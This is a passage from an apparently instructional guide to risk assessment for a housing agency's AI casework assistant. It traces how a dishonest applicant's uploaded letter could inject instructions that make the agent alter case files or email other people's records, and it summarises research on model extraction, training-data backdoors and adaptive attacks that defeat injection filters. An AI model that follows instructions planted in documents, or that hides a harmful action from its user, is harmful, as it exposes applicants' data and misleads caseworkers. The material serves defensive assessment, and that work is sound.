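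- *System prompt and tool descriptions*: revision, author, and who can edit them.
- *Agent account and permissions*: action, resource, scope, whether the agent acts with its own rights or the caseworker's, whether a person must confirm the action, who approved the permission, and when it expires.

The scope should describe what the account can reach, which may be more than the tool names suggest. In the MATRA case study, the agent had no tool for querying the database, but it used its shell command tool to start a database program, and a file in its workspace contained the database password. A register that listed only the tools would have omitted the production database.

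### AI bills of materials as a source

Much of the information about models has to come from suppliers. A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components, with their versions, producers and dependencies. An *AI bill of materials* also lists models and datasets.

The current government baseline for ordinary software is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with partner agencies from other countries. It has 17 data fields, eight of which describe a component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The document adds no fields for AI but refers to a list that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The G7 list contains 50 elements in seven groups, including 13 for models and 10 for datasets.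 These elements cover most of what the agency needs to know about a model, such as its producer, version and hash, which earlier model it derives from, and where its training data came from.

Some of these fields will stay empty for a hosted model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises authors to mark the hash as unknown if they have no access to the model file. CISA also wants authors to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. This distinction is useful in the agency's own register too, because the agency can press the supplier for withheld information when the contract is up for renewal. If the supplier doesn't know where some training data came from, the agency can only note the gap.

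CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used data formats. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) report in *Driving AI Transparency* that both can now describe models and datasets, including their provenance, lineage and licences, though in different ways. According to *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for automatically checking files in these formats, CycloneDX gives a model the component type "machine-learning-model" and a training dataset the type "data". An agency could use these labels to find the AI components in a long file and import them into its register.

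Friedman and Leiserson describe the practical use of AI bill of materials formats as nascent and note that some of the proposed fields are poorly defined. They also argue that the G7 list can't serve as a baseline, because it states that its elements aren't mandatory. A supplier could therefore meet a contract that demands only "an AI bill of materials" with almost any content, so the agency should name the fields it wants. For systems that the EU's AI Act covers, the technical documentation may fill some gaps. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the Act requires a description of software components, training data and data provenance, although it doesn't require a bill of materials as such.

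Hosted services change often. CISA warns that a new bill of materials for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer, and suggests snapshots that customers fetch automatically. The register should therefore give the date of the bill of materials it relies on.

The agency will have to fill in the permission fields itself, using the access rules of the case management software and the email service. The G7 list puts tools among the software that a system depends on and access controls among its security controls, but has no element for what a particular agent may do. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for a system's autonomy, which it thought could help in assessing the impact of a compromise, but left it out. A longer list wouldn't let the supplier fill in these fields, because a supplier can't know which rights the agency's administrators gave the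 agent account.

### The finished register

These choices give the agency 12 supporting assets. Nine of them are components in the ordinary sense, including the staff.

| Supporting asset | Type (further types to check) | Supplier and version | Data it holds or receives | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Service (software, personnel) | Outside supplier; version of 1 September 2026; hash unknown | Prompts with case data; supplier withholds details of training data | Head of digital services |
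| Embedding model | Software | Public download; version 2.1; hash on file | Text of every passage and question while converting it | Head of digital services |
| Vector store | Software (service) | Database vendor; version 5.4 | 200,000 passages from case files, with embeddings and case numbers; passages from guidance | Records manager |
| Assistant application, with tool programs and indexing job | Software | In-house; release 1.8 | Case data in transit | Head of digital services |
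| System prompt and tool descriptions | Software | In-house; revision 31 | Instructions to the model | Head of casework |
| Conversation history, logs and test results | Software | In-house | Questions and replies with applicants' details; known weak points | Records manager |
| Case management software, with upload page | Software | Outside vendor; version 12 | Original case files | Head of casework |
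| Email service | Service | Outside supplier; version unknown | Correspondence | Head of digital services |
| Caseworkers and administrators | Personnel | Not applicable | Whatever they can open | Head of casework |

The other three entries concern what the agent is permitted to do. No asset type fits them well, so the agency uses the closest one and also checks them against the threats to personnel.

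| Supporting asset | Type | Scope | Confirmation by a person | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent account | Software, as credential | Search all passages; read every case, with the agent's own rights | None | Head of digital services | 30 June 2027 |
| Permission to update a case | Software, as configuration | Any field of any case | None | Head of casework | 31 March 2027 |
| Permission to send email | Software, as configuration | Any address, any content | None | Head of casework | 31 March 2027 |

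The expiry dates are useful only if permissions that haven't been renewed by their owner end on those dates. The agency could enforce this in the access rules, or at least set a reminder for the owner. The head of casework owns both permissions because that person can judge whether caseworkers would miss them.

Another assessor could reasonably make some of these decisions differently. The weakest is probably the decision to include the right to read cases in the account's entry instead of listing it separately. The agent reads with its own rights, so a caseworker could use it to open the file of a neighbour or a former partner. If the agency worried more about that than about a dishonest applicant, the right to read cases would deserve its own entry, with the records manager as owner, and the first question would be whether to narrow its scope.

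## Linking the components to the data and functions they support

The housing agency's register lists 12 supporting assets but doesn't give any of them a value. The assessor can't value each one separately, because a component's importance depends on what an incident there would harm. The Spanish guide *MAGERIT v 3* illustrates this with an executive's stolen laptop. The company can buy another laptop, but the strategic information on the stolen one is no longer secret. Breier, in *Asset Valuation Method for Dependent Entities*, likewise expects a correct valuation to show how assets depend on each other as well as how important each one is.

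### Dependency graphs and inherited values

In *MAGERIT v 3*, the analyst arranges the assets in a tree or graph, with information and services at the top and software, hardware, networks, suppliers, buildings and staff in the layers below. An upper asset depends on a lower one if an incident in the lower asset would harm the upper one. Dependencies can be indirect. For example, the agency's function of deciding applications depends on the assistant, and the assistant depends on the vector store, so the function also depends on the vector store.

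The analyst values the upper assets, and the lower ones inherit from them. The volume on techniques in Ministerio de Administraciones Públicas' *MAGERIT* (2006), the previous version, gives the rule as a formula. If $SUP(B)$ is the set of all assets that depend on component $B$, directly or indirectly, then

$$\text{accumulated value}(B) = \max\left(\text{value}(B),\ \max_{A \in SUP(B)} \text{value}(A)\right)$$

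The analyst applies this rule separately to confidentiality, integrity and availability. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called the same rule the maximum principle in its Standard 100-2 (2008), since replaced by 200-2. In MONARC, supporting assets inherit the impacts of the primary asset by default, but the analyst can override them.

The rule takes the highest value instead of a sum because scores on such scales only indicate an order. The Spanish ministry also suggests treating each point as a power of ten. Then a component that carries one asset worth 8 and another worth 5 has a total of $10^8 + 10^5 = 100{,}100{,}000$, which is about $10^8$, so its score is still about 8.

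The same volume has a quantitative version for organisations that can express values in money. Each dependency has a degree between 0 and 1, and a component's value is the sum of the values of the data and functions that depend on it, weighted by these degrees. If a function depends on a component through two routes, each with a degree of 0.5, the combined degree is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so the combined degree can never exceed 1. This version can rank a component that supports three functions above one that supports a single function. However, the agency has no records from which to estimate how far its decisions depend on the vector store, so a yes or no is easier to defend than a figure.

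Assessors shouldn't add up inherited values across components. If the model, the vector store and the case management software all inherit an 8 from the case files, there is still only one set of case files to lose. *MAGERIT v 3* rules out such sums because they count the upper asset, here the case files, several times.

In ITSRM², the system model from process 4 serves as the dependency graph. Each triplet already includes a primary asset and uses its value, so the inherited value doesn't enter the risk formula a second time. The inherited value mainly helps the analyst decide which components to examine first.

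### When many records deserve a higher value

The maximum rule can set a value too low when one component supports many functions or data sets. BSI calls this the cumulative effect and gives the example of a server that runs all the applications for recording customer data. The organisation can work around the loss of any one application, but if the server fails, the organisation loses all of them and may miss its deadlines. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early outline for a revision, also lists aggregation as a factor to consider, but gives no rule for it.

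An assessor should first check whether the existing score covers a single record or the whole collection. The housing agency scored the case files as a collection, so their 8 for confidentiality already reflects a leak of all 10,000 files. Raising the vector store to 9 because it contains so many people's data would count the volume of data twice.

If the score instead describes a single record, the full set of records may need a higher one. Suppose the agency keeps a list of applicants' current addresses and gives one entry a 3. The whole list might show where people who left a violent partner now live. On the power-of-ten reading, 10,000 entries scored 3 each come to $10^4 \times 10^3 = 10^7$, or a 7. This is only a rough check, since ITSRM² doesn't define its scale that way and records can reveal more together than separately. A higher value also makes sense only if one incident could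 expose many records together. A vector store makes such exposure easier, because a single search for passages about leaving a violent partner could return them from many case files.

BSI also describes the opposite, a distribution effect, in which a component handles only a minor part of the data or function linked to it. A client that can retrieve only uncritical data from a highly confidential database may need less protection than the database. An assistant that could search only the agency's published guidance wouldn't need an 8 for confidentiality, even if the same database held the case files.

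### Values for the casework assistant

The agency uses these illustrative scores on the scale from 1 to 10:

| Primary asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Deciding applications (the case-handling function) | – | 8 | 6 |
| Corresponding with applicants and third parties | – | 5 | 4 |

No score for the guidance is above 5. The functions have no confidentiality score because the secrets are in the case files.

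Integrity scores depend partly on how soon someone would notice an error. In BSI's example of a fictional agency, the integrity of benefits data gets the lowest of three ratings because staff detect errors quickly and can correct them. The housing agency can't assume its staff will do the same, because its assistant can change a case file without anyone confirming the change.

The model receives case data in its prompts, so it inherits an 8 for confidentiality. Its drafts influence decisions and its tool requests change case files, so it inherits $\max(8, 7) = 8$ for integrity. It inherits $\max(5, 6) = 6$ for availability.

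The vector store gets the same scores for slightly different reasons. Altering a passage in the store would leave the original case file intact but could give a caseworker a misleading draft. The store therefore inherits its integrity score from the case-handling function.

The permission to update a case inherits an 8 for integrity, and a 6 for availability because an attacker could use it to blank out fields. The agency also enters an 8 for confidentiality, because the fields include the applicant's contact address and a false address would send the next letter to a stranger. The permission to send email can expose case files but can't change them.

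| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Vector store | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Agent account | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Permission to update a case | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Permission to send email | 8 | 5 | 4 |

On its own, the agent account can only search and read, but the other two permissions work only through it, so it also inherits their values.

The 6 for availability is probably too high for the model and the vector store, because caseworkers can decide applications without them, although it takes longer. The agency keeps the 6 until it has tried working without the assistant for a week.

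Four of the five rows are identical, so the values barely help rank these components. They show that a serious incident is possible at each component, but not what an attacker could do there.

### Nine capabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues split confidentiality into four ways of reading an asset and integrity into four ways of writing to it, and leave availability undivided. The examples here apply their scheme to the agency's vector store.

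| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy all passages with an administrator's password |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | Retrieve passages from one closed case |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something from its use or effects | Guess from the assistant's answers that a person has a case |
| Monitor | See whether and how often someone uses it | Count the searches per day |
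| Make arbitrary changes | Change anything | Rewrite any passage as an administrator |
| Make limited changes | Change a part, or change it only in certain ways | Alter passages from one case |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Tamper with the embedding model |
| Contribute | Add data without reading the asset | Upload a letter |
| Withhold | Prevent access | Delete the index |

Stronger capabilities imply weaker ones. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read it, contribute to it and withhold it by deleting it. An attacker who can only contribute can influence and indirectly inspect only their own data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues defined these implications cautiously, so that a defender starts with too many attacker capabilities and rules some out.

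An attacker who controls one part of an asset usually has a weaker capability over the whole. In one example, a training dataset combines data from an attacker with data from a trusted source, and staff inspect the attacker's data while labelling it. The attacker can make only limited changes to their own part, because the changes must escape notice, and can't read the trusted part at all. The attacker can therefore contribute to the dataset as a whole. Capabilities also weaken between assets that depend on each other. For instance, someone who can make arbitrary changes to a model's input can influence its output.

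Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the ability to contribute data "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". In an ordinary database, a new record, such as an applicant's web form, normally doesn't change how the program treats the others. But a model processes everything in its prompt together, so one added passage can change what it does with the rest. Prompt injection works this way, and some attacks on training data need only the same capability. For a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern makes a model misclassify an input, the attacker has to contribute to the training data and later make limited changes to an input, but doesn't need to break into any of the victim's systems.

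Access controls on reading and editing therefore don't address the problem. The agency invites members of the public to add documents, so no setting is misconfigured when they do.

### An enterprise retrieval system

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied their approach to Enterprise RAG, a design for retrieval-augmented generation inside a company. The system takes in documents, email, chat and technical databases, embeds them and stores them in a vector database. Users log in and reach the system through a gateway. LLM Guard filters check content before the software builds the prompt and after the model answers.

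They listed seven assets: the company's data, the embedding model, the vector database, the language model, a dataset for fine-tuning (further training on company material), user queries and generated responses. They considered that an attacker might be able to read the vector database to extract embeddings, write to it to plant malicious ones, or add new entries without changing existing ones.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that could provide such capabilities. One example was a jailbreak, an attempt to make a model ignore its restrictions. It required the attacker to craft queries, get past the filter and receive the unfiltered reply. They judged the vector database and the company's data to be well protected, but thought that careful wording could defeat the filter. They therefore recommended concentrating on the filter rather than adding measures everywhere.

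The case study shows how an analyst can narrow down a long list of components, but it is weak evidence that the approach finds what others miss. In it, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report no attempted attacks on the system. They also describe the capabilities more loosely, as read, write and execute, although "execute" isn't among the nine capabilities. Their jailbreak starts with a user's query, but company email can include messages from outsiders, so someone without a login might be able to add to the vector database by emailing an employee.

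### From a letter to a tool call

The housing agency's upload page has the same opening. Assessors can use the scheme to follow a dishonest applicant's letter through the system and note at each step what the applicant can do and what has to happen next.

| Asset | Applicant's capability | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | Make arbitrary changes | The upload page accepts it |
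| Case files | Contribute | The indexing job extracts the hidden text |
| Vector store | Contribute | A passage from the letter ranks high for a caseworker's question |
| Model's input | Contribute | The model follows the text as an instruction |
| Model's output, including tool requests | Influence | The agent account has the necessary permission |
| Case files, including other people's | Make limited changes, or partially inspect | – |

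The applicant never sees the caseworker's question, the system prompt or the other passages. They also can't choose when the assistant retrieves the letter, and experiments with poisoned vector stores give some idea of how far clever wording can make up for that. But the assistant searches all passages for every case, so it could retrieve the letter while a caseworker is deciding someone else's application.

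The applicant's capability weakens along the path to the tool request, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would expect, but the tools then strengthen it. Permission to update a case lets the applicant turn influence over the output into a change to an income field. Permission to read cases and send email lets the applicant, who started without any ability to read the agency's data, receive a copy of someone else's file. An analyst who rated the letter by the weakest capability on the path would badly underestimate its risk.

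The path also creates a loop in the dependency graph. The vector store takes its passages from the case files, and the case files can now change because of what the model reads in the vector store. Under the maximum rule, every component in a loop inherits the same highest value, which is one reason the agency's scores hardly differ.

### What a data-flow diagram leaves out

Analysts often draw a data-flow diagram to find paths like this one, and the 2006 edition of MAGERIT includes such diagrams among its general techniques. The diagram shows outside parties, programs and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The agency's diagram would have one series of arrows from the applicant through the upload page, the case files and the vector store to the assistant, and another from the caseworker through the assistant to the case management software.

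An analyst could miss the path even though all of these arrows would be correct. Analysts usually concentrate on trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The letter crosses a boundary at the upload page, where the agency scans it for malware. When its text reaches the assistant, that night or months later, it comes from the agency's own database and looks like internal data. The update arrow appears to carry the caseworker's request. In ordinary software, a programmer decides which inputs can trigger an update, so the analyst could treat the two series of arrows separately. Here both series feed into a single prompt inside the model, but the diagram shows only a box labelled "assistant". The update arrow also looks the same whether the agent may change one field or every field of every case.

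Two additions to the diagram make all this harder to overlook, though an experienced analyst might see it without them. The first is to label each arrow with the least trusted person who can write the text it carries. The label stays with the text through every program and data store until something converts the text into a form that can't carry instructions, such as a number in a fixed field. On the agency's diagram, the label "member of the public" would stay with the letter all the way to the model.

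The second addition is a dashed arrow from each kind of text in the prompt to each tool the model can call. The agency's prompts can contain the system prompt, the caseworker's question, earlier messages, retrieved passages and tool results. With four tools, there are $5 \times 4 = 20$ dashed arrows. Retrieved passages and tool results can both contain text that applicants wrote, so at least eight of the 20 arrows start from text the public can write. Of those eight, the four that end at the tools for updating a case and sending email should become risk scenarios first.

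## Threats to the model

The housing agency rents its language model from a supplier and runs its embedding model itself. Many threats affect only one of these arrangements, or harm a different party in each.

### Theft and copying

A model with 13 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. A thief who copies the files has the complete working model for good and can run it without the owner's filters or logs.

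Model theft is a minor threat to the agency, because anyone can download its embedding model and theft of the language model would mainly harm the supplier. The agency would still face an indirect risk. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that attackers can use a copied model or system prompt to prepare attacks on the original system. An organisation that holds valuable weights needs fairly ordinary measures: read access for only a few accounts, encrypted storage, and alerts for large outbound transfers. A customer of a hosted model can only ask the supplier for evidence of such measures.

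Attackers can also copy a model without reaching its files, by sending it queries and studying the replies. An early result against commercial models came from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They exploited the last layer of a language model, which converts an internal list of $h$ numbers into a score for each of the $l$ pieces of text the model could produce next. If $g(p)$ is the internal list for a prompt $p$ and $W$ is the matrix of weights in the last layer, then

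$$\text{scores}(p) = W \cdot g(p)$$

Because $h$ is much smaller than $l$ (typically a few thousand against tens of thousands), at most $h$ of the score lists for different prompts can be linearly independent, and every other list is a linear combination of those. An attacker who collects enough lists can therefore find $h$ by counting the independent ones, then use further algebra to recover $W$ up to a linear transformation.

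Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. That layer is only a small part of each model, and the attack worked only where the supplier's interface exposed enough information about the model's token scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

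A model's capabilities can be copied without access to its scores. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but suppliers' terms may forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing model.

In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on a large scale. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The agencies say the activity began by late 2024 and describe resellers that help to hide where requests come from. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026).

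Such copying is hard to spot from individual requests. Lawfare, a publication on security law and policy, cites Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs had 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy office could produce legitimately. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because each query looks plausible and a suspicious pattern appears only across many requests.

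Suppliers can also alter their models' replies to make them less useful for training, or embed a statistical signal that later shows up in a model trained on them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and six attacks in which the attacker saw only text. How well a defence worked depended on the attack, and the attacks ranked differently when measured by the copy's ability than by its similarity to the original. The target models were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results may not apply to commercial services with their own monitoring.

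NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that suppliers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillation attempts, and they list maximum usage from a new account among the patterns to monitor. An agency that opens an account and immediately tests it on thousands of old cases would fit that pattern. If the supplier mistook the test for distillation, the agency would get worse answers without an error message. The agency should tell the supplier about large test runs in advance and ask how it handles suspected abuse.

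### Recovery of training data and prompts

Models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* summarises earlier research in which attackers recovered personal data from deployed models and gigabytes of training text from services including ChatGPT. Larger models memorise more, as do models trained repeatedly on the same text.

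The housing agency didn't contribute to the training data of either model, so this threat doesn't yet affect its case files. It would if the supplier trained on the agency's prompts, or if the agency fine-tuned a model on old decisions. The main measure against training by the supplier is a contract that forbids it. Before fine-tuning, the agency could remove names and duplicate documents, or it could fine-tune with *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the weights. Deleting a case file after training wouldn't remove what the model had learned from it.

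Prompts and replies can also leak. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of hosted language models. Some of the attacks it cites infer another customer's prompts from response times, which can work when customers share a cache of recently processed text. Others work out the content of encrypted replies from the size of the network packets. The agency's prompts contain applicants' incomes and addresses, so it should ask whether the supplier keeps each customer's cache separate. A deployment reserved for one customer removes the risk posed by other customers but usually costs more.

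### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add documents to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because they don't contain the pattern, or trigger, that sets it off.

Researchers used to express the effort needed to poison a model as a percentage of its training data. This made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that larger datasets require more poisoned text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two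 smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and repeated each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

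Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results show that a large training set offers little protection, but they don't show that anyone can take over a commercial model with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool might need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors they planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The largest models in the study are small compared with the leading commercial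 ones.

The agency can't inspect the supplier's training data, so its main measures are to ask where the data came from and how the supplier screens it, and to avoid letting any model make a final decision. If the agency fine-tunes a model on uploaded documents, applicants will have written some of its training data. Staff would then have to select and check the examples, because a large number of honest ones wouldn't cancel out the effect of a few hundred malicious ones.

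### Tampered model files

A downloaded model file can compromise the computer that loads it. Some formats store a model as Python objects and instructions for rebuilding them, and loading the file executes those instructions. An attacker who alters such a file can run code on the agency's server before the model has processed any text. Zhou and colleagues list this among their supply-chain threats, in which an attacker who controls a model file or the software that loads it may try to plant a backdoor or compromise the host machine.

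This threat applies to the agency's embedding model. The server that runs it receives the text of every passage and every question, so malicious code there could read case files without touching the vector store. (A supplier of a hosted model faces the same threat, but the customer can neither see nor prevent it.)

Fortunately, the measures are well understood:

- Choose a format that can hold only numbers and descriptive data, such as safetensors.
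- Compare the file's hash with one that the publisher provides through a separate channel, since someone who can replace the file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it.
- Load the model under an account with few rights and no internet access.

A matching hash shows that the agency has the file the publisher released, but the weights in that file could still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

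### Version changes by the supplier

The agency's register lists the language model as "version of 1 September 2026". It relies on the supplier for that information. Zhou and colleagues give a formal definition of what the customer would like to verify. Let $M^*$ be the model in the contract and $S$ the system that actually answers. The first of two conditions is that for every request $x$ in the customer's workload,

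$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

Here, $D$ measures how far apart the two systems' distributions of replies are, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The second condition is that the charge matches the published price. The definition compares distributions because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so one unusual reply doesn't prove anything has changed.

A supplier might break the first condition without meaning harm, for example by releasing an update that improves most answers. A reseller might break it to save money by passing requests to a cheaper model. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider.

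The agency can still test the model from outside for changes. It could keep a set of fictional payslips and check every week how often the assistant reads the income correctly. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 right one week and 88 the next. This drop of 7 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be chance. With 1,000 payslips, the standard error would be just over 1 point, and the same drop would be hard to explain by chance.

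A change of model version can affect security as well as accuracy. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests for agents, found that newer or more capable models aren't consistently more robust. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, but the smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. An agency that has tested one version shouldn't assume a more capable replacement resists attacks at least as well. The main measures are to specify a fixed version number in each request, require a notice period in the contract, and repeat the accuracy and security tests before every switch.

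Integrity is still the closest of the three security properties, though the fit is awkward. The way the agency handles applications has changed without its approval, but the supplier is entitled to change its own model, and nobody has altered the agency's data. The risk scenario should therefore name the handling of applications as the primary asset.

### Quotas, costs and withdrawn versions

A hosted model can become unavailable even when the supplier's servers are working, because suppliers limit how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given period. If a staff member starts a large batch job in the morning, it may use up the agency's quota by noon and leave caseworkers without the model. Someone who steals the agency's access key could also use up the quota, and the supplier might then block the account for abuse.

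Agents make costs particularly hard to predict. After each step, the application adds the tool's result to the model's input and sends the whole text again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a request that takes 10 steps processes

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 55{,}000$$

input tokens. An agent that gets stuck and continues for 100 steps processes 5,050,000. It has taken 10 times as many steps but used about 92 times as many tokens. Discounts for repeated input reduce the bill, but it still grows much faster than the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues also list inflated costs among the aims of outsiders who plant content in a model's input, so the cause isn't necessarily a fault.

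Runaway cost doesn't fit neatly under availability, because the assistant may keep answering. It becomes an availability problem once the agency sets a spending cap and the supplier stops the service at that limit. The cap is still useful, but the agency should combine it with measures that take effect earlier, such as a maximum number of steps per request, an alert at half the monthly budget, and a separate quota for batch jobs. With a self-held model, the agency's hardware limits the cost, and overload slows the answers instead.

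The supplier may also withdraw the version of the model that the agency uses. Unlike an outage, this is permanent and usually announced in advance. The supplier will probably offer a successor, but the agency needs time to test it and adjust its system prompt, so six months' notice would be far more useful than 30 days'. The agency could also keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, and make sure that caseworkers can still decide applications without the assistant.

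The embedding model doesn't have this problem, since the agency can keep running its copy for as long as the software supports it. Losing a hosted embedding model would be worse than losing a hosted language model, because the agency couldn't search its store until it had converted every passage again.

### Why models follow instructions in documents

The threat in this scenario is the dishonest applicant. The vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input, which makes prompt injection possible.

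The model receives its entire input as one sequence of tokens. The application can mark where the developers' instructions end and a retrieved passage begins, but those markers are tokens in the same sequence. Developers train models to give some sections priority over others, but the model learns this as a tendency, which unusual text can override. Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces the boundary between the developers' instructions, the user's input and outside content.

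Removing every instruction from the documents wouldn't work either. An applicant may write, "Please send all further post to my sister's address." The assistant should report this to the caseworker, and perhaps act on it if the caseworker agrees. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it, what the user asked for and what the writer is entitled to request, so attacks can't be reliably identified by a filter that is given only the sentence.

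Defences can lower the success rate of attacks considerably, but their reported results often depend on weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including protective wording in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates close to zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

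For two defences based on prompt wording, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants together succeeded in all of them.

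Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power and, when testing filters, also showed them the filter's confidence score. A housing applicant would have neither advantage, so the results show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than what the agency should expect from an average applicant. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

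### Success rates on recent models

Models have improved since then, and most attacks that worked in early tests now fail. Four sets of measurements from 2026 show how much the remaining risk depends on the attacker.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, which newer versions have since replaced. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an automated attacker that revised the text over up to 64 attempts.

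*On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks that had a fixed goal with attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for. It included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for text that would make a model perform a harmless but unrelated action. It used 100 scenarios, with Google's defences outside the model switched off.

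| Test | Models and attack | Success counted per | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models; human attackers | Attempt | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Seven agents; fixed text | Task | 0.49% to 4.00% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Seven agents; revised text, up to 64 attempts | Task | 30.66% to 95.41% |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Seven models; fixed goal | First attempt | 0.0% to 2.2% |
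| *On Task, Off Track* | Seven models; goal close to the user's task | First attempt | 3.4% to 16.4% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon; up to 150 queries | Scenario | 13% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon; up to 320 queries | Scenario | 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash; up to 320 queries | Scenario | 99% |

Much of the spread comes from persistence. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

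$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.005$ and $n = 150$, this is about 53%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some scenarios may resist every attempt. Even so, an assessor shouldn't use the 0.5% success rate per attempt as the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, which is about a hundred times higher in this example.

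An attack's success also depends on the attacker's model. When Kurakin and colleagues used older Gemini models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, no attack succeeded within the first 150 queries in any of the 100 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios when they used Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker. A test result can therefore become outdated as attackers gain access to better models, even if the agency's model stays the same.

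For the housing agency, the attacker's goal matters at least as much. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks that aimed to distort an answer succeeded against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 40.57% of cases, compared with 7.90% for those that aimed to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. A misleading draft may therefore be more likely than an altered case file. *On Task, Off Track* also supports this, since a slightly wrong income in a draft is close to what the caseworker asked for. Asking caseworkers to confirm every update would do little to protect them from a misleading draft.

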